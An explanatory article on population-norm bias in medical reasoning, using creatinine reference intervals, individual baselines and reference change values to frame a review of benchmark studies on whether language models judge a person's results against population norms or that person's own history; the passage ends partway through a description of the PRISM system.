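# Population-norm bias in language-model medical reasoning

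## What makes a measurement normal for one person and abnormal for another?

Population-norm bias is the tendency to judge a person's measurement by what is usual in a population, even when one knows that person's own usual value or could ask for it. Doctors can show this bias, and so can language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, when someone asks whether a blood test result or resting heart rate is normal. Few researchers have looked for the bias directly in language models, but the underlying statistical problem is much older. Laboratories have used population ranges since the 1960s, and their specialists have measured fairly precisely how misleading these ranges are for a single person.

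Creatinine, the marker of kidney function that doctors use most, is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood, so its level rises when the kidneys filter less. Suppose a laboratory prints a normal range of 0.7 to 1.3 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Person A usually has a level of 0.7, but it rises to 1.1 within a week. Person B is muscular, has had a level of 1.4 for years and is well. A's result counts as normal under the printed range even though the rise suggests that A's kidneys are filtering less, while B's counts as abnormal even though 1.4 is normal for B.

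### How laboratories build a reference interval

The printed range is a reference interval, the range that holds the central 95% of results from a healthy reference population. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* (Coskun, 2024) describes the standard method. A laboratory takes one sample from each of at least 120 healthy people, ranks the results, and removes the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. With exactly 120 people, this removes three results at each end, so each limit depends on only a few people. Laboratories are usually advised that the confidence interval around a limit should span no more than a fifth of the reference interval's width. For creatinine, that still allows a confidence interval 0.12 mg/dL wide around the 1.3 mg/dL limit that flags B.

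About 5% of healthy people fall outside the interval on any one test because the interval is set to include only 95% of them. A healthy person who takes 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of at least one result outside its interval (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real tests overlap in what they measure, which lowers the figure somewhat.

A laboratory builds a reference interval from healthy people only, so the interval controls how many healthy people are flagged but doesn't show how many sick people are missed. Readers tend to mistake it for a test of disease, but for diagnosis doctors use decision limits, which researchers derive from patients. Coskun gives the example of fasting glucose, where the cut-off for diabetes is 126 mg/dL and differs from the upper end of the reference interval.

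### The personal baseline

When each person gives only one sample, the 120 results combine differences between people with each person's own fluctuation from week to week. To separate the two, researchers have to sample the same people repeatedly.

In *The EuBIVAS project* (2017), Carobene, Marino and colleagues measured how much creatinine varies within healthy people. They drew blood from 91 healthy adults every week for ten weeks at six European laboratories, then analysed each person's stored samples in a single run in Milan, so that equipment drift would not be mistaken for biological variation. A person's baseline (laboratory papers say "homeostatic set point") is the level around which their values usually vary. Within-person variation is how much the values fluctuate around that baseline, and is written CV_I when given as a percentage of the mean. For creatinine it was 4.4%.

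Between-person variation, or CV_G, is how much baselines differ from one person to another. The EFLM Biological Variation Database's *Meta Analysis for Creatinine* pools studies of this variation for the European federation of laboratory medicine and gives estimates of CV_G between 14.1% and 16.2%, depending on which studies are included.

These two numbers are enough to nearly reproduce the printed interval. Independent sources of spread add as squares, so a CV_G of 15% and a CV_I of 4.5% combine to √(15² + 4.5²), or about 15.7%. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so a population that averages 1.0 mg/dL should have an interval of 1.0 ± 0.31, or 0.69 to 1.31. A single person with a baseline of exactly 1.0 will stay between about 0.91 and 1.09 95% of the time, so most of the width of the printed interval comes from differences between people.

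### The index of individuality

How much this matters depends on the test. The index of individuality is within-person variation divided by between-person variation, CV_I/CV_G. For creatinine it is 4.5/15, or 0.3. By convention, an index below about 0.6 means the reference interval is a poor guide to change in one person, and an index above 1.4 means the interval works well.

The cut-offs correspond to how much of the population's interval one person's own range takes up. If the index is *i*, that fraction is *i*/√(1 + *i*²), ignoring the imprecision of the assay. At an index of 1.4 it is 81%, so the two ranges are nearly the same. At 0.6 it is about half. At creatinine's 0.3 it is 29%, so a person's creatinine can change a lot from their baseline before it leaves the population's interval.

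Some authors invert the ratio. *Current and emerging concepts in biological and analytical variation* (Flatland, Baral and Freeman, 2020) follows the current veterinary recommendation, which divides between-person variation by within-person variation and assay imprecision combined. Creatinine's index is then about 3, and a *high* index means that individuals differ. Readers therefore have to check the formula before interpreting a "high index of individuality".

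The same review has a neat contrast between two tests in the same animals, 14 healthy cats that an earlier study had followed for six weeks. The cats' average sodium levels ran only from 151.5 to 155 mmol/L. An interval for one cat would look much like the interval for all cats, so sodium, in cats, is a test with low individuality. Their average creatinine levels ran from 1.1 to 2.0 mg/dL. A creatinine of 1.9 would be ordinary for one of these healthy cats and a large rise for another. (The index for a test in cats need not hold in people, who need their own studies.)

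Blood counts, like creatinine, have baselines that differ from person to person. Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, examined 20 years of blood counts from the records of generally healthy outpatients in Boston. Over that span, within-person variation was only 30 to 70% as large as between-person variation. Together, nine blood-count baselines distinguished the typical adult from 98% of the others. Baselines shifted somewhat with menopause, pregnancy and chronic disease, but were otherwise stable.

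A low index also means that the 5% of healthy people outside the interval are largely the same people each time. Assuming normal distributions and using creatinine's figures, a healthy person whose result exceeds the upper limit once has about a 60% chance of exceeding it again at the next draw. With an index of 1.4, the chance is about 11%. Repeating the test is therefore a good way to clear up a stray flag on some tests, but a rather poor one for B.

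### The missed change and the false alarm

Person A's creatinine rose from 0.7 to 1.1, which is 1.57 times baseline. KDIGO, the international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease, counts a rise to at least 1.5 times baseline within seven days as acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Yet A's result is close to the middle of the reference interval. A missed change is the error of calling a value like this normal because it lies inside the interval, even though it departs significantly from the person's baseline.

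Anybody with a baseline below about 0.87 can, like A, meet the 1.5-times criterion without leaving the interval, since 0.87 × 1.5 is about 1.3. If baselines spread around 1.0 with a CV_G of 15%, that includes nearly one healthy person in five. The interval works especially badly for A, whose baseline is right on the lower limit. Before rounding, half of A's ordinary results fall slightly below 0.7, so A is more likely to get a result outside the interval when healthy than with injured kidneys.

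Person B has the opposite problem: false alarms, in which a value is called abnormal though it is usual and harmless for that person. Creatinine production depends on muscle mass (Jonker, Aslan and colleagues, 2020, *Critical appraisal and meta-analysis of biological variation estimates for kidney related analytes*), and B has a lot of muscle. B's creatinine of 1.4 will cause a false alarm at most visits if nobody looks at the earlier results.

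The word "harmless" matters in that definition because what is usual for someone may still be bad for them. A person whose fasting glucose has stayed at 140 mg/dL for three years has a steady baseline, but they also have diabetes. A frail, thin person with a steady creatinine of 1.4 may well have chronic kidney disease. B's case is a false alarm because B is muscular, in good health and has a long record of steady results, though a careful doctor might still check cystatin C, a kidney marker that depends much less on muscle. A personal baseline can therefore replace the reference interval for judging whether a person has changed, but it can't show whether they were healthy to begin with.

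Suppose B's next result is 1.1, the same as A's. That is 21% below the level B had held for years. The cause might be muscle loss after an illness, which someone should notice. But the result is no longer flagged, so B's kidneys appear to have returned to normal. A's result is also within the normal interval, even though 1.1 is a steep rise for A.

### How large a change is more than noise?

The 1.5-times criterion is specific to kidney injury. For tests in general, laboratories use the reference change value, the smallest difference between two results from one person that ordinary fluctuation is unlikely to produce:

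RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_I²)

Here CV_A is the assay's imprecision, meaning how much the result varies when a laboratory measures the same sample repeatedly. The right-hand root combines this variation with the person's own. The √2 is needed because the comparison involves two results, each subject to that combined variation. The 1.96 sets the error rate at 5%, meaning that a person whose baseline has not changed will show a difference this large 5% of the time.

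With a CV_A of 2% and a CV_I of 4.5%, the second root is 4.92% and the reference change value is 13.7%. A's rise of 57% is about four times that. B's hypothetical fall of 21% is also well above it, but a 7% change, from 1.4 to 1.5, is not.

The inputs are reasonably well supported. Jonker and colleagues' meta-analysis of studies in healthy adults found a CV_I of 4.5%, lower than the 5.9% laboratories had often used. *Biological variation and reference change value of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* (Thöni, Keller and colleagues, 2022) pooled 37 studies, some of them in patients, and found 5.2%, or 5.0% without outliers. Using 5.2% raises the reference change value only to about 15%.

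The assay affects the reference change value more than the dispute over biology does. Carobene and colleagues ran their samples with two common methods and found an imprecision of 1.1% for the enzymatic one and 4.4% for the older alkaline picrate one. Those figures give a reference change value of about 13% for the first method and 18% for the second. The choice of error rate matters too. In *Moving percentage of failed delta checks*, a 2026 paper on quality control, a laboratory wanted to reject no more than 1% of sound results, so it replaced the multiplier 1.96 with 2.58, which gave 19%. "About 14%" is therefore a fair figure for a decent modern assay, but it varies with the method and the error rate chosen. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because a reported rise from 0.7 to 0.8 looks like 14% when the underlying values could be 0.74 and 0.76.

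The formula compares people with themselves, but its 4.5% is an average of many people's fluctuations. Some people fluctuate more than others, so Coskun uses a separate symbol, CV_P, for the variation that a laboratory measures in one person's own data. The published figures also come mostly from healthy volunteers. Jonker and colleagues found higher values in kidney-transplant patients and in people who had had a heart attack, though it was unclear whether those patients were in a stable condition. The spacing of the samples seems to matter less, since weekly and monthly sampling gave similar estimates. For a person with many earlier results, a personal reference interval can work better than comparing two results. This interval is the range expected for the next result given the earlier ones, and it is less reliable when the record is short.

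The reference change value is also easy to misinterpret. Thöni and colleagues write that a change within the limits has a 95% probability of being due to biological variation. But the formula gives the probability that a stable person stays within the limits, not the probability that a person who stayed within them is stable. Early kidney disease can easily produce a 10% rise. A change below the reference change value can't be distinguished from noise with two blood tests, but it may be with a third.

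A change can be real without being important, and guidelines often set their thresholds well above the noise. Thöni and colleagues work through a patient whose estimated filtration rate, a measure of kidney function that doctors calculate from creatinine, starts at 60. They conservatively estimate that a drop below 53 exceeds ordinary fluctuation, but the guideline definition of progressing kidney disease requires a 25% drop, to below 45. For A's creatinine, the corresponding gap runs from about 0.8, where the rise stops looking like noise, to 1.05, where it counts as acute injury under the 1.5-times rule, and the whole gap lies inside the reference interval.

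### What a language model has to work with

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is. It produces an answer by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Developers train the model by adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions on an enormous body of writing, and then to favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. That writing includes medical textbooks, guidelines and health websites, so a trained model can usually reproduce a creatinine interval, the 1.5-times criterion and the formula for the reference change value. The training text almost certainly doesn't include A's blood tests, so they have to be supplied in the context. The context is everything the model receives when it answers, including the question, instructions,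 records and tool results. If A types only that their creatinine is 1.1 and asks whether this is normal, the model has the interval from training but lacks the earlier 0.7, unless the model's reply prompts A for it or a tool retrieves A's records.

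## Do language models judge people by the group average?

A direct test of population-norm bias would hold a measurement fixed and change only what is usual for the person. A researcher could give a model a creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL twice, once for someone whose usual level is 0.7 and once for someone whose usual level is 1.1, and ask whether the result is worrying. A model that compares each result with the person's usual level would flag the rise from 0.7 but not the steady 1.1, while a model that uses only the reference interval would classify both as normal. No published study appears to have run this experiment with any measurement.

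Nobody has measured how strong the bias is in language models, or even clearly shown that it exists. Studies of related questions suggest that good recent models can use a person's own baseline when told to. These studies don't show what a model does by default when someone pastes in a result and asks whether it's normal.

### Taking the person's history away

The study closest to the missing experiment removes the baseline instead of changing it. *WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real users of wearable devices, each with up to 500 days of daily measurements. Every question has ten options, so guessing scores 10%. A program works out the right answer from the person's own data, for example by checking whether resting heart rate is at least 1.5 standard deviations above that person's mean for the past 28 days. The prompt includes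 both the person's own data and population percentiles for five measures, including resting heart rate and sleep.

When Lee and colleagues deleted the earlier history and kept the recent measurements, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 75.9% to 39.8% on questions that depend on the history. Its accuracy on questions about the recent period alone barely changed (58.1% and 58.0%), so the model was using the personal baseline. But 39.8% is four times the guessing rate, and the model did about as well (42.6%) when it saw no wearable measurements. Something other than the person's record, perhaps the population percentiles or the wording of the options, accounted for much of its accuracy.

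Among other models given the full history, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82.4% on questions about unusual episodes, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.8% and the older GPT-4o scored 31.9%. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model preferred the group average, because finding a baseline in 500 rows of numbers takes a lot of arithmetic. When GPT-5.4 could run Python code, its accuracy on questions that require calculation rose from 45.0% to 72.9%.

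One comparison in the same study tests the bias more directly. Some pairs of measurements, such as steps and energy burned, rise and fall together almost by definition. For others, such as resting heart rate and stress level, a model has to work out the link from the person's data. Lee and colleagues chose pairs of both kinds with equally strong links and asked models how strong the links were. GPT-5.4 was right on 63% of the predictable pairs and 15% of the others, which is close to guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% and 94%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71% and 67%. A model that answered from general knowledge despite having the person's record would be expected to show a gap like GPT-5.4's. However, only 29 questions concerned the less predictable pairs, and judging a link between two measurements differs from judging whether one measurement is normal for someone.

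All of these questions also specify which standard to use. A question about unusual episodes in a person's record requires comparing the person with themselves, so a right answer shows that the model can make this comparison, but not that it usually does so without being prompted.

The evidence from hospital benchmarks is less clear. In *RealICU*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested models as advisers on 94 intensive-care stays and compared their advice with the judgments of physicians who knew how each stay turned out. Their system kept notes on how each patient differed from what would be expected of an average patient. Deleting those notes made the open model Qwen3-235B more likely to suggest an action the physicians endorsed (60% of the time, up from 53%) but made Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to (56%, down from 68%). This mixed result hardly supports Shen and colleagues' suggestion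 that current models "default to medical-generalist priors". In about 80% of the notes, the system predicted that the patient would be some kind of exception, as its instructions encouraged, which looks more like too much personalising than too little.

In one of their cases, the patient had a heart defect that lets blood bypass the lungs, and a usual oxygen saturation of 85–93%, where a healthy person would have 96% or more. The system advised giving oxygen to keep saturation at 88–92%. The physicians had warned against pushing it above 95% and wanted oxygen given only if it fell below 85% or the patient had symptoms, so the advice was scored as dangerous. Shen and colleagues attribute the advice to the system giving too much weight to an earlier crisis in the same stay. The system hadn't simply applied the healthy range, since its target was within the patient's usual range.

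*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario that requires comparing creatinine with the patient's own baseline. Overall accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 76.1% across 16 systems, but it pools that scenario with 24 others, so it can't be used to judge how well the systems made the comparison.

### Changing the measurement instead

The closest controlled experiment on single measurements changes the measurement but does not vary the patient's baseline. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) cut the records of 1,001 intensive-care patients in Boston down to what staff knew at admission. They then changed one item at a time, either a vital sign, such as raising a heart rate from 89 to 120, or the patient's age, gender or ethnicity. This produced 166,731 altered notes. Eight models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and two specialised for medicine,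 predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and how long they would stay in intensive care. The models saw either the full note or a template that listed only the vital signs and demographics.

The averages across the eight models, for changes in vital signs, were:

| Prediction | Type of note | Moved in the "correct" direction | Changed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Full | 67.1% | 4.4% |
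| Death in hospital | Template | 87.9% | 21.9% |
| Length of stay | Full | 65.2% | 3.4% |
| Length of stay | Template | 81.0% | 29.0% |

The models do react to vital signs, mostly in a sensible direction, but it is difficult to define a correct reaction. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues sorted each vital sign into bands from clinical guidelines and counted a prediction as moving correctly if risk rose as the value got further from the normal band. For systolic blood pressure, the normal band is 90–119 and anything from 140 up is "very high". If a patient who has lived with a pressure of 150 for years arrives in intensive care at 112, the guideline bands treat the change as an improvement, so a model should predict a lower risk of death. A doctor who knew the patient might see a drop of 38 points and start looking for bleeding or infection. The reverse problem arises for the patient with the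 heart defect, whose oxygen saturation is often 91% or less on an ordinary day, which the bands class as "very low".

A model that judged everyone strictly by population norms could therefore get a perfect score, and a model that took baselines into account would lose marks for it. So a high score is no evidence against population-norm bias. This isn't a flaw in the study, which set out to test whether models respond to severity.

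The models' predictions shifted much less with full notes, which contain the patient's medical history and medications, than with templates. That could be good judgement, because a fast heart rate means less in a patient whose history explains it. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that the additional text dilutes the effect of the vital signs. The study can't separate the two because nobody edited the history. The length-of-stay predictions were also barely better than chance (26–29% accuracy with four equally common categories), so it's hard to read much clinical reasoning into how they shifted.

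The demographic changes test a different sense of judging by group, which is how much a model's prediction depends on the patient's demographic group. Age had the largest effect. Gender and ethnicity shifted the average prediction only a little, but they changed the predicted category in up to 23% of cases. Where the difference was significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients.

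Effects that small need to be compared with the effect of ordinary rewording. *Compared to What?* (2026) does this for another set of medical prompts and finds that only 5 of 120 tests showed a larger effect than a paraphrase of similar length. Rewording is a less likely explanation for the vital-sign results, because sensitivity to wording alone would move predictions in the correct direction only about half the time. Some group effects are also large. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shifted its answers by about 22 percentage points both when the examples in the prompt justified no shift and when they justified a shift of 23 points.

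### How steady is a model's idea of normal?

If a user gives a result without the laboratory's printed reference interval, the model has to supply one from its training. Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for reference intervals 726,000 times over five days. The imaginary patient was always a 30-year-old man or woman, 170 cm tall and weighing 70 kg. After discarding badly formatted answers and tests with inconsistent units, the researchers had 246,842 intervals for 47 tests.

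The answers varied widely. For the median test, the coefficient of variation was 26.5% for the lower limit and 15.8% for the upper limit. GPT-4o was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers varied nearly four times as much at the upper limit. Answers varied most for tests that laboratories haven't standardised.

Suppose a model's upper limit for creatinine centred on 1.3 and varied by 15.8% from one conversation to another. Person B from the previous section, whose creatinine has been 1.4 for years, would be over the limit and get a false alarm in about seven conversations out of ten. The model would be judging B by "the population" without having a single population standard. The real scatter for creatinine is probably smaller, because laboratories have standardised it better than many tests.

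Meyer and colleagues asked models only for the limits of a range. No prompt included a result or a history, so the study can't show whether a model would have disregarded its range for a patient with a known baseline. In one case, a model did try to adjust a range for a person, but did so incorrectly. Asked about the transplant drug ciclosporin, it multiplied the usual range of 50–200 ng/mL by the patient's weight and got 3,500–14,000.

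Models can also exaggerate how far a value falls outside a correct limit. Physicians who reviewed *LLMonFHIR*, an app that explains patients' own health records to them, found that it was mostly accurate when comparing values with the normal range. But some answers called a value excessively high when it was only just above the range. That would make a false alarm more frightening for someone like B.

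### New facts and textbook cases

A model can use a personal baseline only if information about the person can change its answer. *The Reliability of LLMs for Medical Diagnosis* (Subedi, 2025) tested whether it does, using GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Subedi rewrote two invented cases into nine variants, with new symptoms, histories and test results that should have led to a different diagnosis. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in seven of the nine variants and Gemini in five. Physicians judged GPT-4o's response appropriate in five variants and Gemini's in six.

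In ten other cases, Subedi kept the clinical facts the same and added irrelevant details, such as a yoga retreat or a fondness for knitting. GPT-4o changed its diagnosis in three of these and Gemini in four. So both models react to what a prompt tells them about a person, even when it is irrelevant. Nine variants of two cases are too few to estimate any rates. The variants also added new findings, whereas a baseline changes the meaning of a finding the model already has. A model could be good at using new findings and bad at using baselines.

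Newer models do well on tests of laboratory medicine. Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, gave ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all 100 cases from a textbook for medical students and junior doctors. The models' main diagnosis fully matched the reference answer in 88%, 84% and 82% of cases respectively. The models also answered 94–96% of 500 multiple-choice questions correctly. Blinded experts found clearly unsafe or guideline-breaking advice in 2% of ChatGPT's answers, 4% of Gemini's and 5% of DeepSeek's.

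These scores make it unlikely that such models would misjudge A or B through a lack of medical knowledge, but they don't show that the models would judge either correctly. A textbook case typically describes one illness and its initial investigations in a patient sick enough to illustrate the disease, and the results tend to be ones that would be abnormal for anyone. A model with a severe population-norm bias could therefore do very well on these cases. The models may also have been trained on the book, and each answered each case only once, so the study didn't measure how much their answers vary.

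### Ten years of Apple Watch data

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, ran the best-known test of a chatbot on one person's long record. He connected ChatGPT Health, a new feature that reads fitness data and medical records, to a decade of his Apple Watch data, which included 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. The feature was open only to people from a waiting list. Fowler describes the test in *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

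ChatGPT first praised his sleep and activity and told him to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and it gave him an F. When he asked whether he deserved to fail, ChatGPT backed down, called the grades a blunt reading of device data, and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. He did, and the grade rose to a D. Anthropic's Claude, which had just gained a similar feature, gave him a C.

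Fowler's doctor rejected the F. The doctor said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless". Fowler's doctor did order another blood test, which neither chatbot had suggested. It included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease.

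Fowler then asked again several times. ChatGPT's grades ranged from F to B, and Claude's from C to B minus. ChatGPT sometimes lost track of his age, gender and recent vital signs, and sometimes didn't use blood tests it had access to. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce this variation, and that ChatGPT might weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. Anthropic said that chatbots' outputs naturally vary.

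A population standard was appropriate for Fowler's question, so ChatGPT's use of one doesn't make the F an example of population-norm bias. He had asked for a grade for heart health, and such a grade is a comparison with other people. ChatGPT based much of it on VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. Ten years of steady VO2 max readings can't show whether the level is good, just as a steady fasting glucose of 140 doesn't rule out diabetes.

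ChatGPT relied on weaker evidence, the watch's estimate of VO2 max. A proper test needs a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates are 13% too low on average, so a true value of 40 would show up as about 35. ChatGPT also relied on heart-rate variability, which Topol considers too fuzzy to be a main factor. Claude also accepted the VO2 max data uncritically and gave it a D plus.

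ChatGPT did compare Fowler's resting heart rate with his own earlier readings, but this comparison may have gone wrong too. His chart showed big swings whenever he got a new watch, so the "notable increase" may have been partly due to a change of sensor. If so, ChatGPT used a badly built personal baseline rather than ignoring the baseline. *AskWearables* (2026) describes software that avoids this problem by calculating each baseline from the last 28 valid days on the same device. When the user changes watches, the baseline starts again and needs at least 14 valid days.

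None of this explains how ChatGPT could give both an F and a B in answer to the same question about the same decade of data. The difference looks like random variation, plus whatever information ChatGPT failed to retain. Norms could still play a part, since a model can't apply the right norm without the person's age and sex. But if grades vary this much, any single grade, including the F, is weak evidence about how the system reasons.

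Fowler did like ChatGPT for narrower questions, such as how his activity had changed after he had children, which compares him with himself. His test shows that an early product graded one man's health badly and inconsistently. To show population-norm bias, he would have had to ask about a reading that is unusual for most people but typical for him.

### How strong is the evidence?

| Claim | Main evidence | Strength |
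|---|---|---|
| Some models can use a personal baseline when the question calls for it | Lee and colleagues | Moderate: real records, but only one model's results with and without the history |
| Some models answer from general knowledge when they should read the person's record | Lee and colleagues | Weak to moderate: large gaps in some models and small ones in others, from few questions |
| Models' own reference intervals vary from answer to answer | Meyer and colleagues | Strong for three old OpenAI models, unknown for current ones |
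| Models judge a person's value by the group's norm when they have that person's baseline | No controlled experiment | Very weak: anecdotes with other plausible causes |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all of their models in these studies. The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are the most dated, and they include all the results from the reference-interval and added-context studies. A model's age matters a good deal here, since GPT-4o got 32% of the unusual-episode questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82%. The scores of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are a better guide to current systems, but they probably understate how well those systems can do when asked to use a baseline.

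## Why would a model fall back on the group average?

Population-norm bias is still unproven in language models, so any account of its causes is partly guesswork. Researchers have studied several mechanisms that could produce it, some involving what a model learned in training and others the information it receives. It helps to know which mechanism is at work, because a hospital can quickly rewrite a prompt but can't retrain a commercial model.

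### The average is often the best guess

If a model knows nothing about a person except one creatinine result, population figures are the best information it has. A result of 1.1 mg/dL meets the 1.5-times criterion for acute kidney injury only if the person's baseline was below 0.73. If healthy baselines average 1.0 with a CV_G of 15%, fewer than 4% of people have a baseline that low. Most people with a result of 1.1 have a baseline near 1.1. So "this is within the normal range" is a reasonable first answer for someone who pastes in only the number. The same answer becomes population-norm bias when the model has person A's earlier result of 0.7, or could get it by asking.

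Population data remain useful even when the patient's history is available. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026), which draws on nearly two billion laboratory measurements, found that purely personal reference intervals flag too many results as abnormal, and that these flags predict later harm poorly. Such intervals can also treat a chronic disease as normal for that person, as with the steady fasting glucose of 140. Some pull towards the average is therefore correct, and the right amount depends on how long and steady the person's record is.

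In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested whether models move away from the average when they get better information. They told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and asked how likely each arrangement was. Then they revealed that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and asked again. Both models moved from the base rate to nearly the probability they would get by applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, to their own estimates.

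That evidence was nearly conclusive, since the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero in at least 99% of trials. A few earlier creatinine results are much noisier. The order of the questions also affected the answers. When Claude estimated the surgery rates first, all 210 of its final answers were 100%; otherwise, the median was 95%. So these two (now old) models could set aside a group average, but applying that result to blood tests is an inference.

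Asking for the baseline is a separate skill. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written grading criteria for each one. On tasks involving health data, GPT-5 scored 23% for "context awareness", and 50% when the prompt included a list of general criteria, among them asking for missing information. The score covers more than requests for earlier results, but the increase suggests that GPT-5 could attend to missing context better than it did by default.

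### What the training text contains

Textbooks, laboratory leaflets and health websites all repeat the reference interval for creatinine. An account of one person's creatinine over ten years is rarer, and its numbers apply only to that person. A model that learns by predicting text could therefore learn to associate creatinine strongly with "0.7 to 1.3", but learn only weakly to check what is usual for the person.

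Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, tested how far simple associations in training text can go. They took 719 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, each asking for the most likely of five diagnoses. GPT-4o picked out five clinical details per question, such as "double vision". A program then counted how often each diagnosis appeared in a training corpus, and how often it appeared near each detail. It scored diagnosis *d* as

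score(*d*) = Σ log C(*d*, *xᵢ*) − (*k* − 1) log C(*d*)

where C(*d*, *xᵢ*) is the number of times the diagnosis appears within about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of detail *xᵢ*, C(*d*) is the number of times it appears at all, and *k* is the number of details. The second term keeps a disease from winning just because people write about it a lot. (The program adds a tiny constant to each count to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) In one question, "muscle weakness" appeared near myasthenia gravis 49,856 times and near multiple sclerosis 27,264 times, and the program correctly ranked myasthenia gravis first.

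| Corpus | Counting program | Language model | Simple combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | OLMo 7B: 44.1% | 47.3% |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | LLaMA 65B: 47.0% | 50.8% |

Guessing would score 20%. Dolma is the text that OLMo learned from, while RedPajama is an open reconstruction of LLaMA's training text.

This shows that a program with no understanding of the patient can match a language model on exam questions by counting words, but not that the model works the same way. OLMo and the program were both right on 24.8% of questions, compared with the 20.6% expected for two unrelated methods with their scores. If OLMo had worked much like the program, the overlap should have been far larger. OLMo and LLaMA were also weak models that got fewer than half the questions right, so word counts may explain less of what current models do.

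This evidence supports the explanation even less directly for personal baselines, because Jia and colleagues counted links between symptoms and diseases. They did not compare how often the corpus states a norm with how often it follows one person's results, and the explanation needs that comparison. Training text also contains rules about personal change, including the 1.5-times criterion for creatinine. If the bias comes from the balance between norms and personal comparisons in the text, models should judge change better for creatinine than for tests whose guidelines seldom mention a patient's earlier values.

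### Treating missing information as normal

Guessing that someone's baseline is average does little harm as long as the answer labels it as a guess. It causes problems when a system records the unknown value as a normal one. If a program fills in a missing creatinine baseline with 1.0, A's result of 1.1 looks like a 10% rise when the actual rise is 57%, and B's result of 1.4 looks like a 40% rise when there was no change.

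MedCalc-Bench, a standard benchmark in which models calculate clinical scores from patient notes, counts a finding as absent or normal if the note doesn't mention it. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) measured the effects of this convention using 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical calculators. One of these was HEART, which sorts patients with chest pain into low risk (0–3 points), moderate risk (4–6) and high risk (7 or more).

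His alternative is to leave missing values unknown and work out which scores are still possible. Suppose the note supports 2 points and doesn't give troponin, a marker of heart damage worth 0 to 2 points. The total could be from 2 to 4, which spans low and moderate risk, so the program prompts for the troponin result. If the note supports 0 points, troponin can't change the risk category, so the program doesn't prompt for it.

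When Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes, this method put 99.4% of patients in the right category. Treating missing findings as normal reduced that to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. Real notes are less complete. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough information to determine the category, and for HEART the figure was 13%.

The models themselves seldom made the mistake, though. Haiku recorded an unmentioned finding as absent about once in 45 cases. Claude Opus 5.5, working alone and free to ask questions, was right in 99.6% of cases. It answered too early in 0.2% of cases, or 2.7% when the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong or incomplete replies. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also found such errors uncommon, using a scoring system that deducts points for treating untested values as valid.

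So the evidence points to the convention more than to the models. But Opus had a list of every input the calculator needed and someone to ask. A person who pastes in a creatinine result provides no such list, and neither study tested whether a model notices that the person's usual level is missing. Vera Zúñiga's method could be extended to test this. A result of 1.1 indicates a kidney injury for some plausible baselines but not for others, so a model should ask about earlier results. A result of 0.9 would indicate an injury only if the baseline were 0.6 or lower, so asking would rarely change the answer.

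### Labels added before the model sees the value

Laboratories commonly print an "H" beside any result above the reference interval, so B's 1.4 may reach the model already marked as high compared with the population. Developers sometimes build the same comparison into their software.

*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes PRISM, a system built on Google's open medical model, MedGemma, that predicts outcomes such as death within 24 hours for emergency patients. Before the model runs, a program sorts the patient's measurements into "critical findings" and "within normal limits". A value counts as critical if it is outside a published reference interval or more than two standard deviations from the population mean (a z-score beyond ±2). The program labels a critical value "elevated"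 or "low" if it is up to 30% past the limit, and adds "critically" if it is further out.

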